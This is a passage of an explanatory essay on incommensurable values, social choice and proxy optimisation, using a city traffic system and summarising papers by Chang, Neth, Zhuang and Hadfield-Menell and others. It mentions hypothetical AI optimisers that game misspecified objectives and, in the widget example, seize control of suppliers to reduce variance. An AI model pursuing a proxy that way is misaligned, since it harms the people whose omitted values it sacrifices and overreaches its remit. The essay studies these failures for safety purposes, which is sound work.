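The philosopher Ruth Chang replies with a case in which the person comparing two options seems to know everything relevant. In *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002), someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea doesn't taste better than the coffee either.

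A resident can be wrong about a road in a way that she can't be wrong about her own taste in tea. For judgements that can be wrong in this way, Chang imagines an appointments committee that has studied two philosophers' work exhaustively and concludes that neither shows more talent. Anyone who blames ignorance for that conclusion has to explain why careful committees keep reaching it by mistake.

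Another version of Chang's argument doesn't depend on a verdict about any particular pair. Suppose that one second can never turn Road from worse than Quiet into better than Quiet. If the time Road saves starts out so large that Road is clearly better, and shrinks gradually until Road is clearly worse, then at some point Road is neither better nor worse. Road can't be exactly equal to Quiet at that point, because half a second more would then make it better and half a second less would make it worse. One second would then have turned Road from worse into better, which contradicts the supposition.

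That reasoning resembles the old puzzle about baldness, in which plucking one hair never makes a man bald, yet plucking them all does. Some philosophers conclude that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. For some range of time savings, perhaps four to twelve minutes, it may be neither true nor false that Road is better than Quiet. Saving five more seconds usually leaves Road within that range, which would explain why it doesn't settle which option is better. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the argument in its title can't distinguish this kind of vagueness from a case in which the options don't compare at all. John Broome went further and argued that vagueness rules out incommensurability, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that other philosophers have found many counterexamples to a principle his proof relies on.

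Chang herself thinks such options can be compared, even though neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls them *on a par*. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Her argument uses a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to an invented hack called Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. One small difference in one respect shouldn't make comparable people incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo.

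The council can run the same test by adding one night-time lorry at a time to Quiet until it is plainly worse than Road. If a single lorry can't make the difference between comparable and incomparable, then Road and the original Quiet are comparable, even though neither is better and they aren't equal. Chang admits that her arguments resemble the baldness puzzle, and in the last stage of her case she argues that they are not versions of it. An advantage of the vagueness view is that it needs no fourth relation, since it is already widely accepted that words like "better" can be vague.

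The choice between these views affects what a designer should do. If the council is ignorant, there is a correct exchange rate between seconds and lorries, and the council might find it through research. If "better" is vague, a range of rates is acceptable and no fact makes one of them the correct rate. If the schemes are on a par, the council may be justified in choosing either, and on Chang's later view it can give itself a reason to stay with its choice by committing to it. Raz and others think some options are *incomparable*, so that no comparative relation holds between them. Many philosophers believe nobody could then justify choosing one over the other. Amartya Sen's more lenient standard allows any option that isn't worse than another on offer.

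Under a lenient standard, a council could choose Road, swap it for a slightly noisier version of Quiet, and then swap that for a slightly slower version of Road. Each swap is permissible, but the council ends up with a worse road than it started with. This is a practical argument for completeness, though not a decisive one. Broome answers that a council that chooses Road over Quiet has already decided against anything worse than Quiet. If it remembers what it has turned down, it can avoid the loss without a complete ranking.

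### Hard choices for an optimiser

A machine could reproduce the council's verdicts by using a range of weights. Suppose Road scores 8 for speed and 2 for quiet, Quiet scores 2 and 8, and the council accepts any weight on speed between 0.4 and 0.6. Road wins at 0.6 and Quiet wins at 0.4, whereas two plans that tied at every weight would be equal. Raising Road's speed score to 8.1 changes neither result, which matches step 3 of the argument.

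In a paper at a 2026 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Wang argues that the two standard methods of optimising for several values, scalarisation and the Pareto front, cannot identify a hard choice. Scalarisation always produces a winner or a tie. A Pareto front can contain two plans that are exactly equal, two that are incommensurable, and two of which one is obviously better, but it doesn't distinguish these cases.

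Wang's example is a study of liver transplants that simulated hundreds of allocation rules using American records. One rule ranked patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. Setting the penalty determines how far urgency is traded against distance, so the rule then produces a single ranking for each liver. The researchers plotted the trade-offs between deaths, regional inequality and transport distance, and left the choice of rule to policymakers.

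As a remedy, Wang sketches an ensemble of systems that might detect hard choices, but detecting a hard choice wouldn't resolve it. People often resolve hard choices by deliberating until their own priorities change, and Wang doubts that designers should give machines the freedom to do the same without thinking hard about what they would be giving up.

In a write-up from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Chang criticises the habit of adjusting weights until the output looks acceptable, as the designers of many reward functions for self-driving cars had done. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes her project to build hard choices into AI design. The project has an AI safety grant funded by the British government.

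### Prices for life and nature

Some critics of cost–benefit analysis object to the official price of a statistical life because they think lives should not be priced at all. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that lives and friendships should be valued in a different way from commodities. Chang traces the idea to Kant, who separated things with dignity from things with a price. If the values of a child and a beach holiday could be measured on one scale, a parent's feelings about losing them should differ only in amount, but for most parents they differ in kind.

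Anderson adds that people often have no good reason to compare such goods. Someone who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship will normally ask what she owes her mother and her friend, without ranking their overall value. Chang replies that people sometimes have to make comparisons Anderson considers pointless. A council with one budget for woodland and ambulances has to compare the two.

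Raz makes a related argument about marriage. People who are offered a large sum to leave a spouse for a month are usually indignant, and Raz thinks that having companionship requires refusing to compare it with money. But if the two were incomparable, neither would rank above the other. Chang observes that people who would never sell a friendship would gladly give up money for one, which suggests that they rank friendship higher. The same goes for a city that would never sell an ancient wood but would pay to save one.

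The economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling applied the objection to cost-benefit analysis in American regulation in their book *Priceless* (2004). They argued that official prices for life, health and nature misrepresent what people value, and that the method neglects benefits that nobody can price.

Economists usually argue that any decision implies a price. A council that turns down a $30 million crossing expected to prevent one death has treated preventing that death as worth less than $30 million, whether or not it wrote a figure down. Leaving the figure unstated can also lead to more deaths. Suppose the council spends $20 million on junction lights that prevent one death, and refuses ten crossings that would each cost $2 million and prevent one death. Spending the money on the crossings instead would prevent nine more deaths.

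Public bodies can't avoid trade-offs, as the reply says, but the junction example compares lives with lives, so the council doesn't need to put a price on a life there. It needs one only when it sets its total safety budget. Even then, the implied price follows from the council's choice and doesn't prove that it weighed lives and dollars on a common scale. If two budgets are on a par, next year's council could choose the other without making a mistake.

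The critics also can't hold that life always comes first. Chang describes an emergency-room doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on fine meals. Few people would say she has misjudged the value of life. Aristotle denied that money could measure every value, though he hinted that it might serve well enough for practical purposes. That seems a reasonable position for a transport department, as long as it doesn't treat the prices it assigns as a complete account of what matters.

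### Whether one reward is enough

Computer scientists have had a similar dispute. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis* that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is Enough* (2021), arguing that reward maximisation could account for intelligence and its associated abilities. They held that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that a general method for maximising it would also cover the special cases.

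Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a list of separate rewards is the more general case, since a single reward is a list with one entry. They pointed to plans that weighted sums miss, and to goals, such as strict priority, that no single number can represent. They also argued that separate rewards make a system more adaptable. A system that has tracked speed and quiet separately can change its behaviour almost at once when the council changes its priorities, whereas one given only the total has no record of what each part contributed.

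The argument about adaptability is the strongest of these, and it holds even if every value can be traded against every other. The objection to weighted sums doesn't rule out single numbers in general, since multiplying the scores avoids the problem. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that animals can't combine pain and hunger into one signal because they work on different timescales. This is less convincing, since a single score could depend on both how badly hurt and how hungry the animal is. A system with several rewards also still needs some rule for choosing what to do.

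Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when the reward hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is everything the system observes and does. If the preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward for each step can be the change in utility from that step. But that reward may depend on the whole history, which the system may not remember.

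For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom. Putting a step *t* in front of two possible futures must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor γ(*t*), between 0 and 1, whatever those futures are. The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward *r* and a factor γ such that

u(*t* followed by *h*) = r(*t*) + γ(*t*) × u(*h*),

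where u is utility and *h* is the history that comes after *t*.

An ordinary wish for fairness can break the fifth axiom. Suppose residents want lorries to alternate between East Street and West Street. After a night on East Street they prefer West, so the formula requires u(West) to be greater than u(East). After a night on West Street they prefer East, which requires the opposite. No reward based only on tonight's route can express this goal, but the city can solve the problem by including last night's route in what the system observes. Multiplying a plan's total speed by its total safety raises the same difficulty, because the value of another point of speed depends on how much safety has built up so far.

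*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state, and gave efficient procedures for checking whether a given task is one of them. Adding memory can often fix this, but not when a goal violates completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function cannot encode goals that involve incommensurable values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the same criticism of utility functions. So the reward hypothesis holds for goals that satisfy the axioms, and the remaining disagreement is about whether human goals do.

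### Weighing one person against another

Even if every resident had a complete ranking of plans, the city would still have to combine the rankings. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and nearby residents among those with a stake in a self-driving car. The right weights may vary by region, so the same car might need different rewards in different places.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives each person a utility function but no natural unit or zero point. Suppose Ana commutes across town, and her utility is 1 for Road and 0 for Quiet. Ben lives beside the route, and his utilities are the reverse. Adding their utilities gives a tie. But Ana's numbers multiplied by ten describe her preferences just as well, and then Road wins by 10 to 1. Her choices between gambles can't show which version to use.

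The city therefore needs an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement about how much a gain to Ana matters relative to a loss to Ben. Neth notes that a true utility function covering several people's well-being assumes someone has already solved this problem. Giving everyone a scale from 0 to 1 is one possible answer, but it treats a resident who would be slightly annoyed by the lorries the same as one who would never sleep. Measuring gains by what people would pay gives more weight to the rich.

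The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if three conditions hold. Each person's preferences over gambles must satisfy the four axioms, society's preferences must satisfy them too, and society must be indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is indifferent between them. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the city still has to decide how to weigh Ana's utility against Ben's.

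Peter Diamond, another economist, objected to applying independence to society. If Ana and Ben have equal claims to something that only one of them can have, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to Ana. But if society is indifferent between Ana having it and Ben having it, independence requires society to rank the coin toss no higher than giving it to Ana.

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem uses only the order in which each person ranks the options. Arrow wanted a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive ranking for society. If everyone prefers one option to another, society's ranking should place it higher. How society ranks two options should depend only on how people rank those two, and no one person should dictate the result. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all these conditions.

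Majority voting shows how such a rule can fail. Suppose the city adds a tram scheme, and three equal groups of residents rank the options as follows:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | Road | Quiet | Tram |
| People living on the route | Quiet | Tram | Road |
| People without cars | Tram | Road | Quiet |

Two of the three groups prefer Road to Quiet, two prefer Quiet to Tram, and two prefer Tram to Road. Majority voting therefore gives society circular preferences.

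Sen later proved that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when each person's preferences are given as utility numbers, as long as those numbers can't be compared between people. Allowing such comparisons makes it possible to avoid the result, and Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities is one way to do so.

Training a reward model on many people's choices also determines how much each person's preferences count relative to the others', usually without anyone deciding this. The standard method counts every recorded choice equally, so a rater who judges a thousand pairs of answers has ten times the influence of one who judges a hundred.

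## What happens to the values a proxy leaves out

Even if the city had settled how to weigh Ana's utility against Ben's, its traffic system would still optimise only average travel time. Since this proxy neither rewards nor penalises the attributes it omits, one might expect them to improve about as often as they get worse.

In *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He made the argument in an online discussion of Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014) and didn't offer a proof.

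An omitted variable may be pushed to an extreme because changing it improves the proxy. A pedestrian crossing takes green time away from cars. If removing it saves a tenth of a second on the average trip, the proxy improves, and the score includes no penalty for the change. The same is true of the next crossing and the one after that. The system has no reason to change anything that doesn't affect travel time, such as the colour of the lamp posts, so Russell was right to write "often".

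The remark seems less plausible when the goal is an ordinary value instead of a maximum. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers a system that makes widgets. If its goal is to make as many as possible, it gains by dominating the world's widget industry. If its goal is to make exactly 15, it could apparently just run an efficient factory. But output varies from day to day. Suppose the system's score is −(*v* − 15)², where *v* is the number of widgets. Its expected score is then

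−(variance of *v*) − (average of *v* − 15)².

Running the factory well is enough to make the last term small. To shrink the variance, the system has to remove the causes of unpredictable output, which could mean building excess capacity and taking control of its suppliers.

A city that asked for an average trip of exactly 30 minutes would have the same problem. A plan that averages 30 minutes with a standard deviation of four minutes scores −16, while one that averages 31 minutes with a standard deviation of one minute scores −2. The system could raise its score by banning football matches and street markets, because they make trip times vary. Tolerating a few minutes either way would reduce this incentive without removing it.

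### A world with a limited budget

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) used a model to prove a version of Russell's remark. Their model represents the world as a list of numbers, one for each attribute that the machine's designer cares about. True utility is continuous and rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.

Two kinds of limit restrict which states the machine can bring about. Each attribute has a *floor*, the lowest value it can take, and the total cost has a maximum. Raising any attribute raises the cost, which can be in money or in something else, such as a city's road space or hours of green light. Every attribute can improve at once until the cost reaches its maximum, and after that, more of one means less of another.

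The designer gives the machine a proxy that includes only some of the attributes and rises with each one it includes. The machine then gradually changes the world, staying within the limits, until the proxy is as high as possible. The model assumes nothing else about how the machine works, so it applies equally to a learning algorithm and a traffic department.

### Why omitted attributes fall to their floors

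Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem shows that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. To see why, suppose the traffic system settles while quiet is still above its floor.

1. Make the city slightly noisier. The proxy doesn't depend on quiet, so its score stays the same.
2. Quiet uses up some of the budget, so reducing it leaves a little unspent.
3. Spend that on more speed. Costs change continuously, so a small enough increase will fit within the budget.
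4. The proxy score is now higher than before, so the original state didn't have the highest possible score, and the system would not have settled there.

This proof does not depend on what residents think of quiet. A referee for NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, objected that it assumes without justification that true utility always rises with each attribute. But as Neth points out, the theorem needs this assumption only for the proxy.

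The theorem therefore also covers some proxies that share no attribute with the goal. Suppose people care only about *x* but maximise *y* because the two have been correlated in the past. If both draw on the same budget, maximising *y* reduces *x* to its minimum. Neth suggests that this explains why correlations disappear under optimisation pressure, as Goodhart observed with the money supply.

Step 2 is more open to question. Some omitted attributes improve as a by-product of speed, as when smoother traffic burns less fuel. The model allows for this while part of the budget is unused, but it assumes that once the easy improvements are gone, making any omitted attribute worse always frees resources that the machine can use to improve the proxy. If dirtier air never allowed faster traffic, the theorem wouldn't apply to clean air.

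The theorem doesn't prove that anyone is worse off, either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". If the city's noisiest possible street is only a little noisier than a library, residents may gladly accept the noise in return for speed.

### Ranking posts for advertising revenue

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that ranks posts for a website's users. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the amounts of all four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of these amounts can add up to at most 100.

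The best use of this budget is to set each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. But well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers include only advertising revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. If the floors are zero, the system eventually raises each of these to √50, or about 7.07, and reduces the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.14.

Whether that is a loss depends on where the site began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a site that starts by showing posts in chronological or random order, which gives it high diversity and well-being. To put invented numbers on this, suppose the measured attributes start at 2 each and the omitted ones at 6 each. If the system treats the attributes in each pair alike, the site passes through these states:

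| Each measured attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the system uses up slack in the budget, and users lose nothing. It then trades away some diversity and well-being, which still helps users slightly until all four attributes reach 5. After that, each gain in the proxy requires a larger loss of diversity and well-being than the one before. The last 0.14 points of proxy use up two points of diversity and well-being. *Take Goodhart Seriously* makes the general claim that when a proxy omits features that matter to the goal, optimisation reduces them by arbitrarily large amounts for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy.

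Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that true utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes they put in the proxy. This result depends on their choice of starting point, though. If the omitted attributes had started at 4 each instead of 6, the site would have been worth 12, and optimising the proxy would have left it better off.

The loss also depends on how many attributes the proxy omits. In this example, optimising a proxy that adds up *m* of the four attributes gives a final total of 10√*m*, which is 10 for one attribute, 14.14 for two and 17.32 for three. If the designer could also measure diversity, adding it to the two-attribute proxy would recover more than half of the loss relative to the best state. The site that started at 16 would then end with a higher total than it began with, even though optimising the proxy would still drive well-being to zero.

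### When the loss has no limit

The loss is limited here because the attributes can't go below zero. A further theorem, which depends on a condition called *compactness*, describes how large the loss can get if the attributes' minimum values are lower.

For any level of true utility, however low, consider the set of states that fit within the cost limit and are at least as good as that level, ignoring the floors for the moment. Compactness requires that moving far enough in any direction leads out of this set, either by exceeding the cost limit or by reaching a state worse than the chosen level.

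Compactness rules out trades that stay worthwhile for ever. Neth gives an example in which it fails. Suppose *x* + *y* can be at most 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. Giving up one unit of *x* always allows one more unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much. Each trade raises true utility and the trades can go on for ever, so maximising *y* does no harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds if and only if, for any subset proxy, any omitted attribute and any level of utility, there is a floor for that attribute low enough that optimising the proxy leaves utility at or below that level.

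The proof that compactness leads to this result extends the proof about floors. Call a state acceptable if it is at least as good as the chosen level. Compactness guarantees that a highest proxy score exists among the acceptable states within the budget. If the floor leaves room, the machine can start from a state with that score, lower the omitted attribute slightly, and use the freed budget to raise the proxy further. A machine that keeps raising the proxy must therefore pass the highest score of any acceptable state, and every state it reaches after that is unacceptable.

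Compactness is more plausible if each attribute has diminishing returns or rising costs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the extra utility from a little more of the attribute divided by the extra cost. For the website, an attribute with value *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*). When the measured attributes are at 7 and the omitted ones at 1, a small amount of budget adds seven times as much utility if it goes to the omitted ones, but optimising the proxy moves budget from the omitted attributes to the measured ones.

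Strictly, however, the website example can't illustrate an unlimited loss, even though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as meeting the theorem's conditions. The cost rule squares each value, so −3 costs as much as 3, and pushing well-being below zero would free no resources for advertising. The total would therefore end at 14.14 even if the floors were far below zero.

### Neth's two objections to compactness

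Neth, a philosopher, reconstructs the case against proxies as a short argument:

1. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted attribute to its floor.
2. It is bad if every omitted attribute is at its floor.
3. So maximising the proxy is bad.

The theorem about floors establishes premise 1 if the process converges. Premise 2 is a claim about what people value in the states available to them, and Neth doubts that compactness is the right way to support it.

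His main example has two attributes, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), whose sum is true utility. Neither can go below zero, and 2^*x* + 2^*y* can be at most 20. The best state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a true utility of 6.64. If beauty is too hard to measure and the proxy is happiness alone, optimisation leads to about (4.25, 0), with a true utility of 4.25.

That is a serious loss for a world that starts at (3, 3), worth 6, but a world that starts at (2, 2), worth 4, gains 0.25. Neth writes that "the lower bound rescues us." Compactness can't explain why the proxy fails in one world and not in the other, because it depends only on the utility function and the cost limit, and so holds in both.

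If beauty could fall to −1 instead of stopping at zero, the proxy would lead to (4.29, −1), worth 3.29, and the world that started at (2, 2) would also lose. With a floor of −10, the final state would be worth about −5.68. Happiness would be only 0.07 points higher than with a floor of zero, while beauty would be ten points lower. This is the unlimited loss that the theorem describes, but it happens only if beauty can really fall that far.

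Neth's other objection is that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Suppose utility cannot fall below zero. Then every state within the cost limit has a utility of at least zero. Without the floors, the set of these states is unbounded, because it is always possible to have less of everything, and so the set is not compact.

Neth shows what is wrong with this by replacing *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + e^−(*x*+*y*)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states in the same order as the old one, so the proxy still leads to the same corner and people have the same reason to regret it. But compactness, which held for the old function, fails for the new one. Neth adds that unbounded utility functions cause problems of their own when decisions involve uncertainty.

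This objection is a fair criticism of using compactness to explain proxy failure, but not of the theorem. The theorem is about unlimited losses, so it has to exclude cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get. But a city needs to know whether it would end up worse off than it is today, not whether its losses could be unlimited.

For that purpose, requiring compactness only at the current level of utility would be enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof deals with one level at a time, so it would still hold. Neth's utility function, which takes values between 0 and 1, would meet this requirement from a start at (3, 3), but the objection about floors would remain.

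### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every possible state that maximises true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Maximising the proxy puts all the omitted attributes at their floors, so under Minimal Balance it can't maximise true utility.

Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing attributes to people bargaining over a fixed sum. The proxy represents only some of these people, and a good settlement would rarely give the others nothing. That seems right for most values people hold strongly, but there are exceptions, and one of Neth's own examples satisfies Compactness but not Minimal Balance. The constraint is 2^(*x*+3) + 2^*y* ≤ 20, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. People would like more *x*, but increasing it would reduce *y* so much that the best state has no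 *x*, and maximising the proxy leads to that state.

Minimal Balance supports only the weak claim about Goodhart's law, that maximising a proxy does less good than maximising the real goal. From (2, 2), maximising the happiness proxy leads to a state much worse than the best one but still better than the start.

The strong claim is supported by a condition called *Actual Balance*: some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor would be worse than the present. Optimising the proxy ends in such a state, so it eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. In the example of happiness and beauty, the best possible state without any beauty is worth 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds at (3, 3), where optimising the proxy does harm, but not at (2, 2), where it helps.

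Neth gives the example of a university department that uses its number of publications as a proxy for success in research. The department may do well to publish more papers even if they are slightly less significant. But Actual Balance holds if its current papers have some significance and no number of worthless papers would be as good.

The two conditions also require less of true utility than compactness does. Stretching the utility scale unevenly can destroy compactness, as the function between 0 and 1 showed. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states compare. Neth notes that this ordering needn't be complete. So someone who accepts the small-improvement argument and thinks Road and Quiet can't be ranked may still accept Actual Balance. They only have to agree that today's city is better than any city in which the streets are as dangerous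 as possible.

Actual Balance is stricter than it needs to be in one respect. The website that started at 16 would be worth 17.32 with diversity at zero and the other three attributes at 5.77, and the same is true with well-being at zero instead. Actual Balance therefore fails, yet optimising the two-attribute proxy still brings the site down to 14.14. This happens because the proxy drives diversity and well-being to zero together, whereas Actual Balance tests one attribute at a time and allows all the others to be ideal. It would be enough to require that every state with *all* the omitted attributes at their floors be worse than the present.

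Either version comes close to assuming its conclusion. Given the theorem about floors, harm follows from Actual Balance in one step, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether the condition is true. A city can still check the condition by asking whether residents would swap the city they have for the fastest one the budget allows, if that one had no safe way to cross a road. Most would refuse. If the law already guarantees a crossing outside every school, the floor for safety is higher and the answer is less obvious.

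### The cost of using a proxy

Because true utility is hard to measure, using a proxy isn't necessarily a mistake, even if it leads to a loss. Neth defines two quantities that help assess the choice. *Ideal proxy loss* is the utility of the best possible state minus the utility of the state that the proxy leads to. *Actual proxy loss* is the utility of the present state minus the utility of that final state.

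For happiness and beauty, the ideal loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.40, wherever the world starts. The actual loss is 1.75 if the world starts at (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, if it starts at (2, 2). The ideal loss is never smaller than the actual loss, because the best state is at least as good as the present one. Minimal Balance guarantees that the ideal loss is positive, and Actual Balance guarantees the same for the actual loss.

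Suppose that learning enough about beauty to maximise true utility uses up *c* units of that utility. Neth's rule is that learning this is better than using the proxy if *c* is less than the ideal loss. A city could also leave things alone. The table compares all three options for a few invented values of *c*.

| Start | Cost *c* | Pay and maximise true utility | Maximise the proxy | Do nothing | Best option |
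|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0.5 | 6.14 | 4.25 | 6 | Pay |
| (3, 3) | 1 | 5.64 | 4.25 | 6 | Do nothing |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 5.64 | 4.25 | 4 | Pay |
| (2, 2) | 2.5 | 4.14 | 4.25 | 4 | Maximise the proxy |

Maximising a crude proxy is the best choice only in the last row, where measurement is expensive and the world starts out in a bad state. A world that is already fairly good has less to gain from optimisation and more to lose. These definitions assume that only one state maximises the proxy. If several do, Neth suggests judging the proxy by the worst of them.

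The calculation also assumes that someone can work out the losses in advance, which requires knowing the true utility of at least the present state and the final one. The proxy was supposed to avoid much of the need for that knowledge. Neth regards this as part of a wider dilemma for decision theory, in which a utility function broad enough to capture what people care about is usually too complicated to write down, while a simpler one is open to proxy failure.

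### Including every value with the wrong weights

Including every value in the proxy may not solve the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade those attributes off at the wrong rates.

Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant run by an AI agent that is rewarded for the number of meals it serves and for customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. Its ingredient budget is fixed, so it can serve many cheap meals or fewer good ones. Every efficient choice lies on the Pareto front. They prove that for any state on the front, even the one in which the agent sacrifices satisfaction completely, some proxy that rewards both attributes leads there. Such a proxy can therefore lower true utility to a given level if and only if some state on the front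 is that bad.

In Neth's example, giving a value a very low weight can be as bad as leaving it out. Suppose the proxy is happiness plus *w* times beauty. At (4.25, 0), a small gain in beauty requires giving up one nineteenth as much happiness. If *w* is below 1/19, that trade lowers the proxy, so optimising it drives beauty to zero, as if the designer had left beauty out. With *w* = ½, optimising the proxy leads to about (3.74, 2.74), worth 6.47, close to the best possible total of 6.64. A rough weight is therefore much better than none, as long as it isn't extremely low.

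Cross and colleagues say they prove only that harmful proxies exist. They don't calculate how likely a training process is to produce one. Optimising a proxy that includes every attribute does at least end on the Pareto front. It could lead to the worst state of all only if the set of possible states had an unusual shape, which Cross and colleagues call "not terribly natural".

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures how much detail a proxy needs, in bits of information about the true reward function. It concludes that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising the proxy unless the number of bits is astronomical. With fewer bits, the agent would do better to act on no information, which would at least preserve the present level of performance. But the paper also proves that, for any amount of information, some proxy improves on present performance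 if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

### How far the theorems reach

Neth stresses that his results concern the long run. They establish where optimisation ends but not how quickly it gets there. In his example, a world that starts at (3, 3) first gains from the happiness proxy, because some of the budget is unspent. If the machine wastes nothing, total utility rises to 6.58 before beauty falls. It doesn't return to its starting value of 6 until the world reaches (4, 2), when happiness is at 94 per cent of its maximum, so a machine that stopped at 90 per cent would have done some good. Going on to the maximum means giving up the remaining two points of beauty for the last quarter-point of happiness.

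The short run isn't necessarily safe, however, because the model allows a machine to take any route, including one that destroys a great deal of beauty at the start for a tiny gain in happiness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the designer must plan for the worst possible route, the only safe choice is to switch the machine off immediately. To get more encouraging results, such as a guarantee of improvement when the designer keeps updating the proxy, they have to assume that the machine doesn't waste resources.

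Real AI systems may not maximise a proxy at all. A comment on the Alignment Newsletter issue that summarised the model argues that maximising expected utility isn't a good description of what AI systems do by default. Neth accepts that the assumption is controversial and sets the dispute aside. If a system only repeats behaviours that scored well in training, the theorems describe where further optimisation would lead, which may be quite different from what the system does.

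The basic model also has no uncertainty. Neth sketches a way to add it by treating each attribute as an expected value, and the theorems still hold. But true utility then depends only on the separate averages, so two plans with the same averages for quiet and clean air are rated equally. Residents might reasonably object if one of those plans concentrates noise and fumes on the same nights while the other spreads them out.

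The model also assumes that no one responds to the proxy. Drivers don't find new routes, and the traffic department doesn't change how it records trips. Every change in the model comes from the optimiser, but in a real city a flood or a recession could lower true utility even while optimising the proxy was doing good. Such events could also stop the system from driving an attribute to its minimum, but Neth thinks it would be unwise to count on that.

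Finally, the machine measures every attribute in its proxy perfectly, so all the harm comes from what the proxy omits. A real traffic system also has faulty sensors, and a search over millions of plans will tend to select plans whose travel times the sensors understate.

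## How error in a proxy grows under optimisation

Faulty sensors can mislead the city even if its residents care only about travel time. The proxy then leaves out no value but still differs from the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a proxy and its goal to collapse. They distinguish four variants by the cause of the collapse.

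### The four variants in city traffic

In the *regressional* variant, selecting for a high score on any inexact proxy also selects for noise. Suppose the city tries a hundred signal plans for a week each and keeps the one with the shortest recorded trips. That plan is probably good, but it probably also had a lucky week with dry weather and few roadworks, so trips will get longer once the city adopts it permanently.

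The *extremal* variant occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range in which anyone has compared it with the goal. An engineer might study green lights lasting 20 to 60 seconds, find that longer ones shorten trips, and extend the trend to three minutes. At that length, queues on the side streets block the junctions behind them. Instruments can also fail at extremes. A sensor that counts passing cars works well in moving traffic but records a standing queue as an empty road.

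In the *causal* variant, the city's own intervention breaks the relationship between the score and safety. Suppose the city wants fewer crashes and computes a safety score from crash reports to the police. Dangerous streets produce more reports, which lower the score. If the city closes the desk that takes the reports, the score improves but the streets stay just as dangerous. This can happen even if the city fully understands how crashes, reports and scores are connected.

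Some causal interventions do good. Light traffic shortens trips and prevents crashes, so streets with short trips tend to be safe. If the city reduces traffic to the same low level on every street, trip times and safety may both improve, but the city will no longer be able to tell from trip times which streets are safest.

The *adversarial* variant involves someone else with different goals. If the city pays a contractor according to the safety score, the contractor might pay drivers in minor collisions not to call the police. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed the snakes.

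A consultant may have a reason to exploit errors in a city's software even if the city pays them nothing. Suppose the consultant's client wants a new road past its warehouse. The consultant could submit only plans that include the road and whose time savings the software overstates. When the city picks the plan with the highest estimated savings, the client gets its road.

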